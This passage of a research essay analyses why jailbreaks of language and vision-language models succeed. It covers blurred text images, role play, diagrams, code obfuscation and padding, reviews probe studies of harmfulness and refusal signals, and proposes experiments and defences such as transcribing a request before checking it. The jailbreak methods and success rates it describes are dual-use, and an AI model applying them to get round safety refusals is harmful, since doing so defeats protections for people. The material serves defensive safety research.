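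This is the most direct evidence that models register the harm late. But the delay matters only if the model decides whether to refuse before the harm becomes readable, and it may not decide that in the early layers. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models that read images whether a picture and a request were safe together, such as a traffic light and "Can I cross now?" They copied hidden states from a safe input into the run of a nearly identical unsafe one, one layer at a time, to see when the verdict changed. Information about the hazard passed from the image to the text after it, and then to the final token before the answer. In the three main models, it reached that token 54% to 70% of the way through the layers. A model could therefore detect harm well after the early layers and still refuse.

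Information about a hazard does seem to need to arrive before the later layers, though. The models missed 59 hazards that they could identify when asked about the picture alone. Strengthening attention from the later text to the relevant parts of the image recovered 32 of them, but the same change in later layers recovered only one. The models had been instructed to give these yes-or-no verdicts, and an unprompted refusal may have a different cutoff. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that changes to the early layers of the image-processing component gave strong control over refusal. This shows that early changes can affect refusal, but not that the check takes place in those layers.

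It is also unclear whether the delay is specific to harm. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave models the same tasks in image and text form. The hidden states for the images came to resemble those for the text only in later layers, too late to have much influence on the tokens that followed. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found almost the opposite, that visual states in Qwen2-VL barely change with depth and are usable early on. Both studies included a Qwen2-VL model, so the choice of model alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Neither result alone explains the delay Song and colleagues found, because their sharp images were images too. But a blurred word may need more layers than a sharp one before it resembles ordinary text, and a probe trained on text would then detect its content late, whether or not it was harmful.

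A second probe could check this by distinguishing texts about cooking from texts about sport in the same sharp and degraded images. If the topic also became readable several layers late, the delay would affect reading in general. If only harm became readable late, the case for reduced scrutiny would be much stronger.

The choice of token also affects what a probe detects. In their main text, Song and colleagues take the hidden state from the last token of the model's response, but their appendix mentions only "the last token", without specifying the response. By the end of a response, the hidden state also reflects what the model has written, so a probe might detect a harmful answer rather than a harmful request.

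### Eight times as many tokens

Song and colleagues tested whether degraded images succeed as jailbreaks simply because the model does less computation on them. A low-resolution image is smaller than a sharp one, so the model divides it into fewer tokens and does less calculation in total. To remove this difference, they padded the degraded images to the size of the sharp ones. On Qwen3-VL, padding multiplied the number of tokens by eight, yet the jailbreak success rate was 69.4%, compared with 67.4% without padding and 35.1% for sharp images. On Doubao, padding lowered the success rate from 47.1% to 42.1%, still far above the rate of about 5% for sharp images.

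This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest scarce-computation explanation, that a model needs more total computation to read and check at once. But a blank margin doesn't spread the letters over more tokens, so each token might still have had too much text to represent. The blurring test makes that unlikely, because success still rose sharply when Song and colleagues blurred images they had rendered at the highest resolution, which kept the letters at full size.

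Padding adds no layers, so computation could still be scarce in the sense that the model has too few layers to decode a word and then judge the request. Song and colleagues go further and say the padding test proves that the difficulty of decoding is responsible. But padding doesn't make degraded text any more familiar either, so a gap in refusal training would produce the same result.

### What overlapping clusters can show

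Song and colleagues also argue directly against unfamiliarity as an explanation, using a plot of hidden states from Qwen3-VL-32B. The plot was made with t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Images at 15 and 30 DPI formed separate clusters, while those at 45 to 90 DPI mixed with the sharper ones at 150 to 200 DPI. They take this overlap as proof that the model processes moderately degraded images as ordinary, valid inputs.

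The overlap is weak evidence because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the differences between hidden states, possibly including those that matter for refusal. Suppose that hidden states have 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that degradation shifts just one of them by 4. The average squared distance is then 2,000 between two sharp images and 2,016 between a sharp image and a degraded one. A plot based on distances would show the two groups thoroughly mixed, but a probe that read the one relevant dimension would misclassify only about 2% of the images.

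Something like this may have happened here, since Song and colleagues' own probes scored sharp and degraded images very differently in the early layers. Measurements in the full space are more informative. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) used distances and probes as well as a plot, and found that successful jailbreaks formed a group separate from both refused requests and harmless ones.

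Even perfect overlap would not rule out mismatched generalization. Under that explanation, the model reads the input normally and only its refusals fail, so degraded text should look much like other text in most respects.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a probe trained on ordinary examples could be detecting either harm or an upcoming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

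Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the standard markers that tell the model to begin its answer. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted tended to group with other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped with other accepted requests. Information about harm was therefore clearest at the first position, and information about the coming response at the second.

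The difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests gives a harmfulness direction, and a similar calculation gives a refusal direction. Adding either one to the hidden states of a harmless request made models refuse it. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

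"No" is an ambiguous result because it is both a correct answer and a word that often begins a refusal. A reader raised this in the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the research team accepted that the refusal direction may produce the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline. The evidence for a separate harmfulness signal doesn't depend on this point.

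Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong. On one model, a classifier that used the harmfulness signal caught 75% of jailbreaks based on persuasion, whereas Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%.

Later work on role play fits this pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests remained when a request was wrapped in role play. When the wrapper got the model to answer a request it had refused, 75% to 80% of the difference remained over the words of the request, but only 9% to 14% remained just before the reply. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained just before the reply.

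*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied a jailbreak that supplies the opening words of the model's answer. On one small model, it cut refusals from 100% to 3%. Across four models, the harmful requests that succeeded had average probe scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as the requests that the models normally refused. The jailbreak adds its words after the request, so it could not have changed these scores. The result is still informative because a very strong harm signal did so little to prevent compliance.

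Obfuscation may work differently. In *HARC*, the method that suppressed both the harmfulness and refusal signals hid requests inside computer code, and the signals recovered only moderately during the answer. The paper's proposed defence trains a model so that the two signals rise together. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success of persuasive rewordings from 65.5% to 1.0%, but the success of the code method only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The paper attributes this to the training being able to strengthen only a signal that already exists. On the much larger 70B version, the code method's success fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, so some models may have the signal.

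### Failing to object and failing to notice

These measurements suggest what each human case would look like in a model that has understood the request.

| Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | Strong | Notices the problem but doesn't object |
| Weak | Weak | Strong | Realises too late |
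| Weak | Weak | Weak | Never notices anything objectionable |

The top row includes both a person too distracted to object and a person who sees the problem but gives in to pressure. The second is probably the better comparison for role play, where the request is easy to read. To attribute the pattern to distraction, researchers would have to show that the refusal signal weakens as load increases, while the harm signal stays strong and the instructions stay the same.

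The bottom row describes a listener who took in the whole message but did not suspect it. Distraction can also cause this, as Rosenblatt's less suspicious listeners suggest, and so can ignorance. Someone who has never heard of a particular fraud will follow the pitch attentively and raise no objection. The equivalent in a model is refusal training that never covered the form of the request. The method that hides requests in code comes closest to this row.

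The degraded images are harder to place in the table. If Song and colleagues' probes do detect harm, their success in deeper layers counts against the bottom row. But "late" in their experiment means in later layers, whereas in the table it means after the answer has begun. The probes also can't separate harm from refusal, because they were trained on plain texts. Given Zhao and colleagues' findings, they may have tracked refusal more than harm at the last token of a prompt. Measuring both signals at both positions, at every resolution, would show which row the images belong in.

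### What a probe can miss

Probes can also be wrong about harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several models and got over 98% accuracy on new examples from the same datasets. Accuracy was far lower on other datasets, and one probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On one set of these rewritten requests, a probe for the same model correctly classified only 20.6% as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently relied heavily on the wording of harmful requests in that dataset. A probe trained on 240 texts could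 easily have the same weakness, in which case its late response to degraded images might mean only that a familiar phrase became legible late.

Small changes to the text can disturb a probe even when the meaning is clear. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a single typo rotated the hidden state at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, though most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. After an average of 3.3 small edits near the end of a message, a probe caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4%, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. So a weak harm signal in degraded text may come from the damage to the text. But the size of the rotation showed no consistent trend with depth, so this doesn't readily explain why Song and colleagues' probes failed mainly in the early layers.

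The surrounding prompt also affects how well a probe works. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improved detection on unfamiliar datasets by adding an instruction to classify the message. On two of three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

The refusal signal also does not account for every change in how often models refuse. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an empty image changed refusal rates in five models. The refusal signal moved with the refusal rate in three of them but did not change in the other two.

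An accurate probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' experiments, a probe could predict the verdict up to seven layers before a change to the same token's hidden state could reliably alter it. A probe may therefore detect harm at an earlier layer than the one where that information starts to influence the answer.

### Testing the cause

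To test whether late recognition causes the failures, researchers would have to make the information available earlier and see whether refusals return. Nikankin and colleagues used a suitable method to improve accuracy on ordinary visual tasks. They copied the hidden states of image tokens from later layers into earlier ones and ran the model again from there. On average, this closed about a third of the gap between image and text performance.

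The same procedure could be applied to a degraded image of a harmful request. With $R$ for the refusal rate, the share of the lost refusals that came back would be

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{edited} - R_{degraded}}{R_{sharp} - R_{degraded}}$$

If a model refused 90% of sharp images, 40% of degraded images and 80% of degraded images after the edit, recovery would be 0.8. A high value would support late recognition. If the model never registered the harm, recovery should be close to zero because there would be nothing useful to copy. Recovery should also be low if the model registered the harm in time but its tendency to comply was stronger. Adding the harmfulness direction could help separate these last two cases, because it should do more when that signal is missing than when it is already strong.

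Such experiments need careful controls because almost any disturbance can make a model refuse. When Kwon replaced a hidden state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful requests, refusals returned to 100%, but the average state for harmless requests had the same effect. A narrower edit, which added only the harmfulness direction, restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals under role play, but one of their edits also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. An edit that restored refusals of degraded harmful requests would therefore be convincing only if the model still answered harmless requests at the same resolution.

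## Whether irrelevant load weakens refusal of a plainly stated request

Adding irrelevant load alongside a plainly stated request does not make the request unfamiliar, whereas blurring or encoding it does. It is also the closest test of the human analogy, because Petty, Wells and Brock used flashing Xs to distract people from a clear message. Encoding a request makes the message itself harder to process, as Chaiken and Eagly's difficult vocabulary did.

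Evidence that irrelevant load weakens a model's refusal of a plain request would be the best support for the comparison with distracted listeners. If load has no such effect, obfuscation probably works for some other reason.

*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) borrows a similar distinction from educational psychology, between intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of a task, and extraneous load, which comes from processing things irrelevant to it. For a model, irrelevant load can be material to ignore, such as a photograph or a chapter of a novel, or work to do, such as a sum. Tracking the Xs was work, whereas most of the relevant experiments on models have used material to ignore.

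### Irrelevant photographs and complex diagrams

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StructBreak*, compared the load from unrelated material beside a request with the load from interpreting the request itself, using 100 harmful requests and six models that read images. They reworded each request as part of a role-play scene, then either paired it with a random, unrelated photograph or turned it into a complex diagram that the model had to interpret.

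| Model | Reworded text alone | With irrelevant photograph | As complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 41% | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 37% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49% | 66% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 55% | 37% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 78% | 97% |
| Average | 51.7% | 47.8% | 92.0% |

*Attack success rate.*

Luo and colleagues conclude that irrelevant images don't cause jailbreaks, which is true of the average but not of every model. With 100 requests in each condition, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the fall on GPT-5 could be chance. The falls on GPT-4o and Claude and the rise on Qwen2.5-VL are each about two and a half standard errors, so the photographs probably did lower the rate on the first two models and raise it on the third.

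The control makes it unlikely that an irrelevant image is enough to explain the success of the diagrams. But a photograph gives the model no task to do, so irrelevant work might still weaken refusal. The requests were also not plainly stated. They used role-play wording, which had already raised average success from 27.7% to 51.7%.

The diagrams differed from the photographs in more than load. They changed the form of the request, and the researchers revised any diagram that failed against a test model but chose the photographs at random. Complexity does seem to have mattered, though. On GPT-5, the success rate rose from 43% with the simplest diagrams to about 95%, and stayed there for the most complex. If GPT-5 could still read all the diagrams, that would explain why success did not fall as they grew more complex. When the researchers rendered the diagrams at very low resolution, the success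 rate dropped by 44 to 68 points on every model.

### Long stretches of irrelevant text

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, hid harmful requests, word for word, among passages from unrelated books and ended each prompt with a neutral instruction to act on the hidden text. They counted a response as safe unless a judge model gave it the top score for fulfilling the request. Across 15 models, 100% of responses were safe with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000. Much of the decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%. Without that model, the average at 64,000 tokens would be 97%.

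Some of the safe responses may only mean that the model never found the request. Fu and colleagues checked this with harmless requests hidden in the same way. GPT-oss-20b handled 95% of them correctly with no added text but 75% with 64,000 tokens, where 99% of its responses to harmful requests were safe. If 0.75 stands in for comprehension in the earlier formula, then

$$0.01 = 0.75\,(1-s), \qquad s \approx 0.987$$

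So even after allowing for the requests it missed, this model refused nearly all of the ones it found.

Models did much worse when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered hints. On average, 55% of responses were safe with no added text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it. Having to infer the aim lowered the safe rate by 45 points before any padding, while the longest padding lowered it by only 5 points for a stated request. Inferring the aim is again a load within the message, but the drop may instead reflect a gap in refusal training, which may seldom have included aims that no single passage states.

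Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools, react to padding less predictably. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) placed up to 200,000 random tokens after the description of a harmful or harmless task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the abstract, but only to half its starting value according to the main text. By then Grok's score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so it was unlikely to do much harm. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

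DeepSeek-V3.1's scores on harmful tasks roughly followed an inverted U, rising with up to 50,000 tokens of padding and then returning to about their starting level as the input neared the model's maximum length. Refusals jumped as these scores fell, while the model's score on harmless tasks was only about 10 points lower than without padding. The persuasion account predicts instead that the fall would come from lost comprehension. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some refusals of very long inputs.

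Two smaller results also suggest that extra text does not automatically make a model more compliant. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) attacked models doing spam detection and found that purely irrelevant text did not meaningfully increase successful attacks, even at double length. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for negative opinions about types of institution. All nine complied less often, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, when they had first answered a neutral question on the same topic. Because that question was relevant and already answered, this result doesn't test distraction, but it is a reason to include a control for any harmless text that comes before a request.

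### When the model has other work to do

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gives the best evidence that adding tasks to a prompt can make a model neglect an instruction, although the instructions concerned format rather than safety. Each prompt asked for a response that followed a rule, such as writing only in capitals, and then added up to five problems. A program checked whether the response obeyed the rule. For o4-mini, the share of responses that obeyed it fell from 86.1% with no added problems to 83.6% with one arithmetic problem, 71.1% with three and 66.7% with five. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B also obeyed the rule least often with five problems, but both obeyed it more often with three than with one.

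Compliance fell most for rules about how to end a response, by 50 points in one case, and hardly fell for rules against using commas or certain words. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply a prohibition at every token but has to apply an ending rule at one distant point. With only six prompts for each kind of rule, the pattern is suggestive at best.

It's hard to say which kind of rule refusal resembles. It is a prohibition, which suggests that a model should still follow it when given extra work. But a model usually refuses at the start of its response or not at all, so it may have only one good chance to refuse. A model also learns to refuse in training, whereas Mittal's rules were in the prompt. Placing the rule prominently and adding a reminder raised obedience to between 90% and 100%, but these prompts also dropped the original writing task, so lighter work may explain part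 of the recovery.

Irrelevant tasks can do far more damage than this. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated problems into ordinary test questions, with no harmful request involved. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every type of inserted problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%.

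Conflicting instructions probably explain these results better than load does. Each problem came with an instruction that conflicted with the original task, and injected instructions without a problem also took DeepSeek-R1 below 1%. Harder problems were not consistently more distracting either. On a mathematics test, simple arithmetic lowered Claude's accuracy from 98.0% to 74.4%, while competition problems lowered it only to 95.7%.

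In *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used 520 harmful requests to compare concise, single-goal prompts with long prompts that had several goals and redundant context. With the long prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.5% to 4.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 29.2% to 0.6% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

These figures can't isolate irrelevant load, because extra goals and context may change how a model interprets the request's purpose. The high-load rates are also identical to those the paper gives for its complete attack, which adds two other kinds of pressure to comply, and the low-load rates are identical to those for the same attack without the load. The comparison therefore seems to show what load adds to an attack that already works well. In a separate test, the 14-billion-parameter model refused 96% of the same harmful requests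 under a more neutral framing, so most of its refusals had probably disappeared before any load was added. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and they didn't measure comprehension separately.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that reasoning models refused less often after long harmless reasoning, but the request was part of the puzzle the models were reasoning about. No independent replication seems to have appeared in 2026.

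### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the difficulty of an irrelevant task beside a plainly stated harmful request. An experiment that did so would cross four levels of load with two kinds of request:

1. **Requests.** One set is plainly harmful. The other is harmless but often refused, like Kim and Kim's question about shooting a good photo. Jordan found that models now answer nearly everything in the older test sets of this kind, so researchers would have to sample each request repeatedly to find the ones a given model still refuses. They should then measure the refusal rate afresh, because some requests will have made the list by chance.
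2. **Load.** Every prompt contains sums of the same length and format. At the first level the answers are already filled in and the model has nothing to do. At the other three it has to solve easy, medium or hard sums. No instruction gives the sums priority, and nothing connects them to the request.
3. **Response.** The same judge sorts a single attempt at each request into refusal, real help or neither.
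4. **Comprehension.** In separate runs, the model restates the request under the same load. Because it may decline to restate a harmful one, researchers also test it on harmless requests of matching length and complexity. They score the sums too, to check that the model did the work.

We can derive predictions from each account with the logistic formula used earlier for competing objectives, where $m = a-h$ is the tendency to refuse minus the pull to comply.

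Suppose that $m$ starts at 3 for the harmful requests and 1 for the harmless ones, which gives refusal rates of 95% and 73%. Let $k$ fall from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 as the sums get harder. The accounts then differ in what load does to $m$:

- **Dominant-response rule:** load shrinks whatever tendency prevails, so $m$ becomes $km$.
- **Reduced scrutiny:** $m = w + kv$, where $w$ is a quick reaction to the wording and $v$ is the result of a closer check. Here $w$ is 1.5 for both sets, and $v$ is 1.5 for harmful requests and −0.5 for harmless ones.
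- **Mismatched generalization:** $m$ stays the same, because the request and the format do.
- **Competing objectives:** being told to solve any sum adds to the pull to comply and lowers $m$ by 0.75, however hard the sum is.

| Account | Requests | No work | Easy sums | Medium sums | Hard sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-response rule | Harmful | 95% | 90% | 82% | 68% |
| Dominant-response rule | Harmless | 73% | 68% | 62% | 56% |
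| Reduced scrutiny | Harmful | 95% | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| Reduced scrutiny | Harmless | 73% | 75% | 78% | 80% |
| Mismatched generalization | Harmful | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Mismatched generalization | Harmless | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Competing objectives | Harmful | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Competing objectives | Harmless | 73% | 56% | 56% | 56% |

*Predicted refusal of requests the model has understood. The numbers are invented; the direction of change in each row is the prediction.*

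The harmless requests might separate the dominant-response rule from reduced scrutiny. The harmful ones alone would not, since both explanations predict that refusals will fall steadily as load increases. If the dominant-response rule is right, load weakens whichever response prevails, so the model should refuse the harmless requests less, whereas under reduced scrutiny it should refuse them more, because load weakens the closer check that would have shown they were harmless.

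That second prediction depends on an assumption about why models refuse harmless requests. If they refuse because the closer check mistakenly flags these requests, then $v$ is positive here too, and reduced scrutiny also predicts fewer refusals. A third set, of ordinary requests that the model nearly always answers, would then help distinguish the two explanations. With $m$ starting at −3, the dominant-response rule predicts that refusals of these requests would rise from 5% to 32%, or at least that the model would become noticeably less helpful. Reduced scrutiny predicts little change in these refusals unless the wording is alarming.

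For the harmful requests, attack success also depends on whether the model understands the request, which it might do even alongside the hardest sums because the request is in plain text. If so, the distraction explanation implies that success should only rise as the sums get harder, as acceptance of the weak message did in the 1976 experiment. A fall in success would then be evidence against the explanation, unless the model had become too overloaded to write a usable answer.

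To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90%, researchers would need about 430 independent responses in each cell, or about 3,400 per model across all eight cells. The responses would cost little to collect, but finding enough harmless requests would be harder. Jordan searched more than 7,000 prompts and, after setting aside the clearly harmful ones, found between 9 and 144 per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Repeated answers to one request are not independent, so researchers would probably have to write many of the harmless requests themselves.

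## What the comparison predicts for safety training that relies on reasoning

The comparison with human persuasion suggests that deliberative safety training, which teaches a model to reason explicitly about its safety rules before it answers, could fail when a request is also distracting. This training is an obvious remedy if obfuscated requests succeed because the model checks them too little. But the model writes its safety reasoning in the same place where it decodes a difficult request or works through a puzzle, so it could lose track of its objections, as a shopper who resolves to listen critically can when a toddler starts screaming.

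### How the training works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which the company developed for its o-series of reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a model to reason and to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety rules in front of each of many safety-related prompts, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A reward model that can see the rules filters out poor examples.
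3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answers.
4. It applies reinforcement learning, with scores from the same reward model, so that the model learns to use its reasoning more effectively.

The deletion in the third step is the unusual part. With $x$ for the prompt, $g$ for the rules, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, the second and third steps amount to

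$$(z,y)\sim\pi_{base}(\cdot\mid x,g), \qquad L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\big]$$

The model has the rules in its context when it writes the examples but not when it trains on them, so it has to learn both the content of the rules and how to apply them.

OpenAI sees two problems with ordinary training. Models must respond instantly, with no time to think through a difficult case, and they must infer the rules from labelled examples. The first is close to reduced scrutiny and the second to mismatched generalization. OpenAI's method addresses both, so its success would not favour either explanation.

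In the example OpenAI chose to publish, a user obfuscates a request for help hiding payments from the police by encoding it, and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies the trick and goes through the relevant rules, then refuses. OpenAI also reports that o1 combined resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. But o1 was also a new kind of model with stronger reasoning, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety training.

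*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment to the base model from which training started, and uses this to improve safety while the model is running. If the attribution is right, deliberation restrains the base model's tendencies without fully replacing them, and anything that interrupts deliberation could allow the unsafe behaviour to return.

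### Four predictions

A toy calculation shows what the distraction account implies. Suppose that a model takes $N$ steps of reasoning over a harmful request and uses $d$ of them to decode it or to solve something. Each remaining step has an independent chance $q$ of leading to a refusal. If the model understands the request, the jailbreak succeeds with probability

$$1-s = (1-q)^{N-d}$$

With $N = 30$ and $q = 0.1$, the jailbreak succeeds 4% of the time when nothing needs decoding and 35% of the time when decoding takes 20 steps. Four predictions follow.

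1. Reasoning should prevent fewer jailbreaks when the model must also use it to decode or solve something.
2. A separate check after decoding should restore refusals, because it reserves some steps for the check.
3. A warning to be careful should help less under load, because it raises $q$ without adding any steps. If it doubles $q$ to 0.2, it cuts success by 97% when 30 steps remain for the check, by 69% when ten remain and by 21% when two remain.
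4. Longer reasoning should help only if the model spends the extra steps on the request. With $d = 20$, raising $N$ to 60 cuts success from 35% to 1.5%. If the extra steps all go to decoding, success stays at 35%.

The weakest assumption is that decoding takes steps away from a fixed total. A reasoning model can write more when a request is harder. It can also write out the decoded request in plain words and then process those words from its first layer onwards, which avoids the shortage of layers discussed earlier. Deliberation could therefore help most with obfuscated requests, the opposite of the first prediction.

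Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from prompting a model to check a request or from comparing quite different models. A direct test would compare two copies of one model, only one of which had deliberative safety training.

### When the reasoning has other work to do

Luo and colleagues' experiment with diagrams allows a rough test of the first prediction, because GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not.

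| Form of the request | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 30% | 33% |
| Role-play wording, as text | 60% | 38% |
| Role-play wording, as an image of text | 57% | 42% |
| Role-play wording, as a complex diagram | 93% | 95% |

*Attack success rate.*

As predicted, GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o shrinks from 22 percentage points with role-play wording to 15 when the same wording is in an image, and to zero when the model has to interpret a diagram. Both models may be at a floor in the top row, which would explain why it doesn't appear to fit this pattern. Three of the ten categories in the test set are legal, financial and health advice, which models often give when asked, and those alone would produce a rate of about 30%.

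This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers used GPT-5 as one of their test models when they revised failed diagrams. GPT-5's advantage could have disappeared because the revisions adapted the attack to that model, regardless of any effect on its reasoning.

The experiment with low-resolution images shows that an ability to reason is not enough to prevent jailbreaks. The two large Qwen3-VL models that Song and colleagues tested were both "thinking" versions, which reason before answering, yet jailbreak success still peaked at 67.4% and 86.2%. However, nothing indicates that either model had deliberative safety training, and a model that can reason about rules won't necessarily do so. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* also suggests that reasoning is not enough, since refusals fell after long harmless reasoning. In OpenAI's example, by contrast, o1 decoded and checked a request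 in one chain of reasoning. A single chosen example shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

### Transcribe, assess, respond

The most striking result supports the second prediction. When Song and colleagues had Qwen3-VL transcribe each image and assess the transcript before responding, jailbreak success at the worst resolution fell from 67.4% to 4%.

Qwen3-VL didn't achieve this by refusing everything, since it and two other models refused none of 300 harmless questions about documents. Their answers also improved, with a score for how closely an answer matches the correct one rising from 0.39 to 0.55 on Qwen3-VL and from 0.21 to 0.36 on GPT-4.1. The documents were ordinary, so the test can't show whether the sequence makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The sequence also made outputs 102% longer on average.

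Song and colleagues explain the result by factoring the response into three stages, with $I$ for the image, $T$ for the transcript, $S$ for the safety judgement and $R$ for the reply:

$$P(R,S,T\mid I) = P(R\mid S,T)\,P(S\mid T)\,P(T\mid I)$$

In this formula the safety judgement depends only on the transcript, so the image's poor quality can't interfere with it. But the image is still in the model's input when it makes the judgement, so the middle term should be $P(S\mid T,I)$. This equals $P(S\mid T)$ only if the model ignores the image once it has a transcript. The formula assumes that it does, which may be roughly true.

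The sequence also changes several things at once. It turns the request into plain text, places a check before the answer, and tells the model to look for harm and refuse. The comparison prompt told the model to answer the questions in the picture and do nothing else, which, if anything, discourages a check. The Qwen3-VL results cover only some combinations of these changes.

| Condition | Request in plain text | Told to check for harm | Attack success |
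|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded image | No | No | 67.4% |
| Original text | Yes | No | 31.4% |
| Degraded image, transcribed first | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Degraded image, checked without a transcript | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Degraded image, transcribed and checked | Yes | Yes | 4% |

In the second row, success fell to 4%. If transcription merely turned the image back into text, success should have fallen only to about 31%, the rate for the same requests as text. The explicit instruction therefore probably caused much of the drop, perhaps by counteracting the role-play frame that made the text version succeed so often. This supports the competing objectives explanation, because a stronger push towards refusal would help however legible the request was.

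The missing rows would show how much each part contributes. If transcription alone brought success close to 31%, the return to plain text would explain the whole effect of poor legibility. If the instruction alone brought it close to 4%, the model could already judge the degraded request but had not done so. A further condition could pass the transcript to a fresh copy of the model that never sees the image, which would make Song and colleagues' formula literally true.

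### A separate checker that reads the encoded text

Huang and colleagues tested a form of separation without a transcript by placing guard models, whose only task was to detect unsafe content, before and after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The guards read the whole conversation in its encoded form. Without them, 73.8% of harmful requests succeeded within six attempts.

| Guard model | Effect on attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
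|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Down 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to nearly zero | 96% |

Of the two weaker guards, GPT-4o mini missed most attacks and also blocked some harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku blocked nearly everything, so its apparent success against jailbreaks doesn't show that it can tell them from harmless requests.

The equally capable guard helped surprisingly little, partly because an attacker had six attempts and needed only one to succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the overall figures would imply a success rate of about 20% per attempt without the guard and 16% with it. The guard would then have stopped about a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. That is better than the ten-point drop in the overall success rate suggests, but still poor for a system that makes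 three calls to the model instead of one.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the distraction account. The guard didn't have to compose an answer, so it should have had plenty of capacity for the check. It still had to follow the encoding, so a supporter could say that decoding and judging competed in the guard as they had in the target. Mismatched generalization explains the failure at least as well, because the guard's training, like the target's, would not have covered the encoding.

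Together, the guard test and the image experiment suggest that a separate checker helps little unless it works on plain text. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, attacks and numbers of attempts. Having the guard write out a translation before giving its verdict would be an easy way to make the comparison more exact.

### Warnings under load

Luo and colleagues added a safety prompt to their test with diagrams and tried it on 20 requests. They told the model to summarise the intent of the image, judge whether following it would be unsafe, and help only if it was clearly safe.

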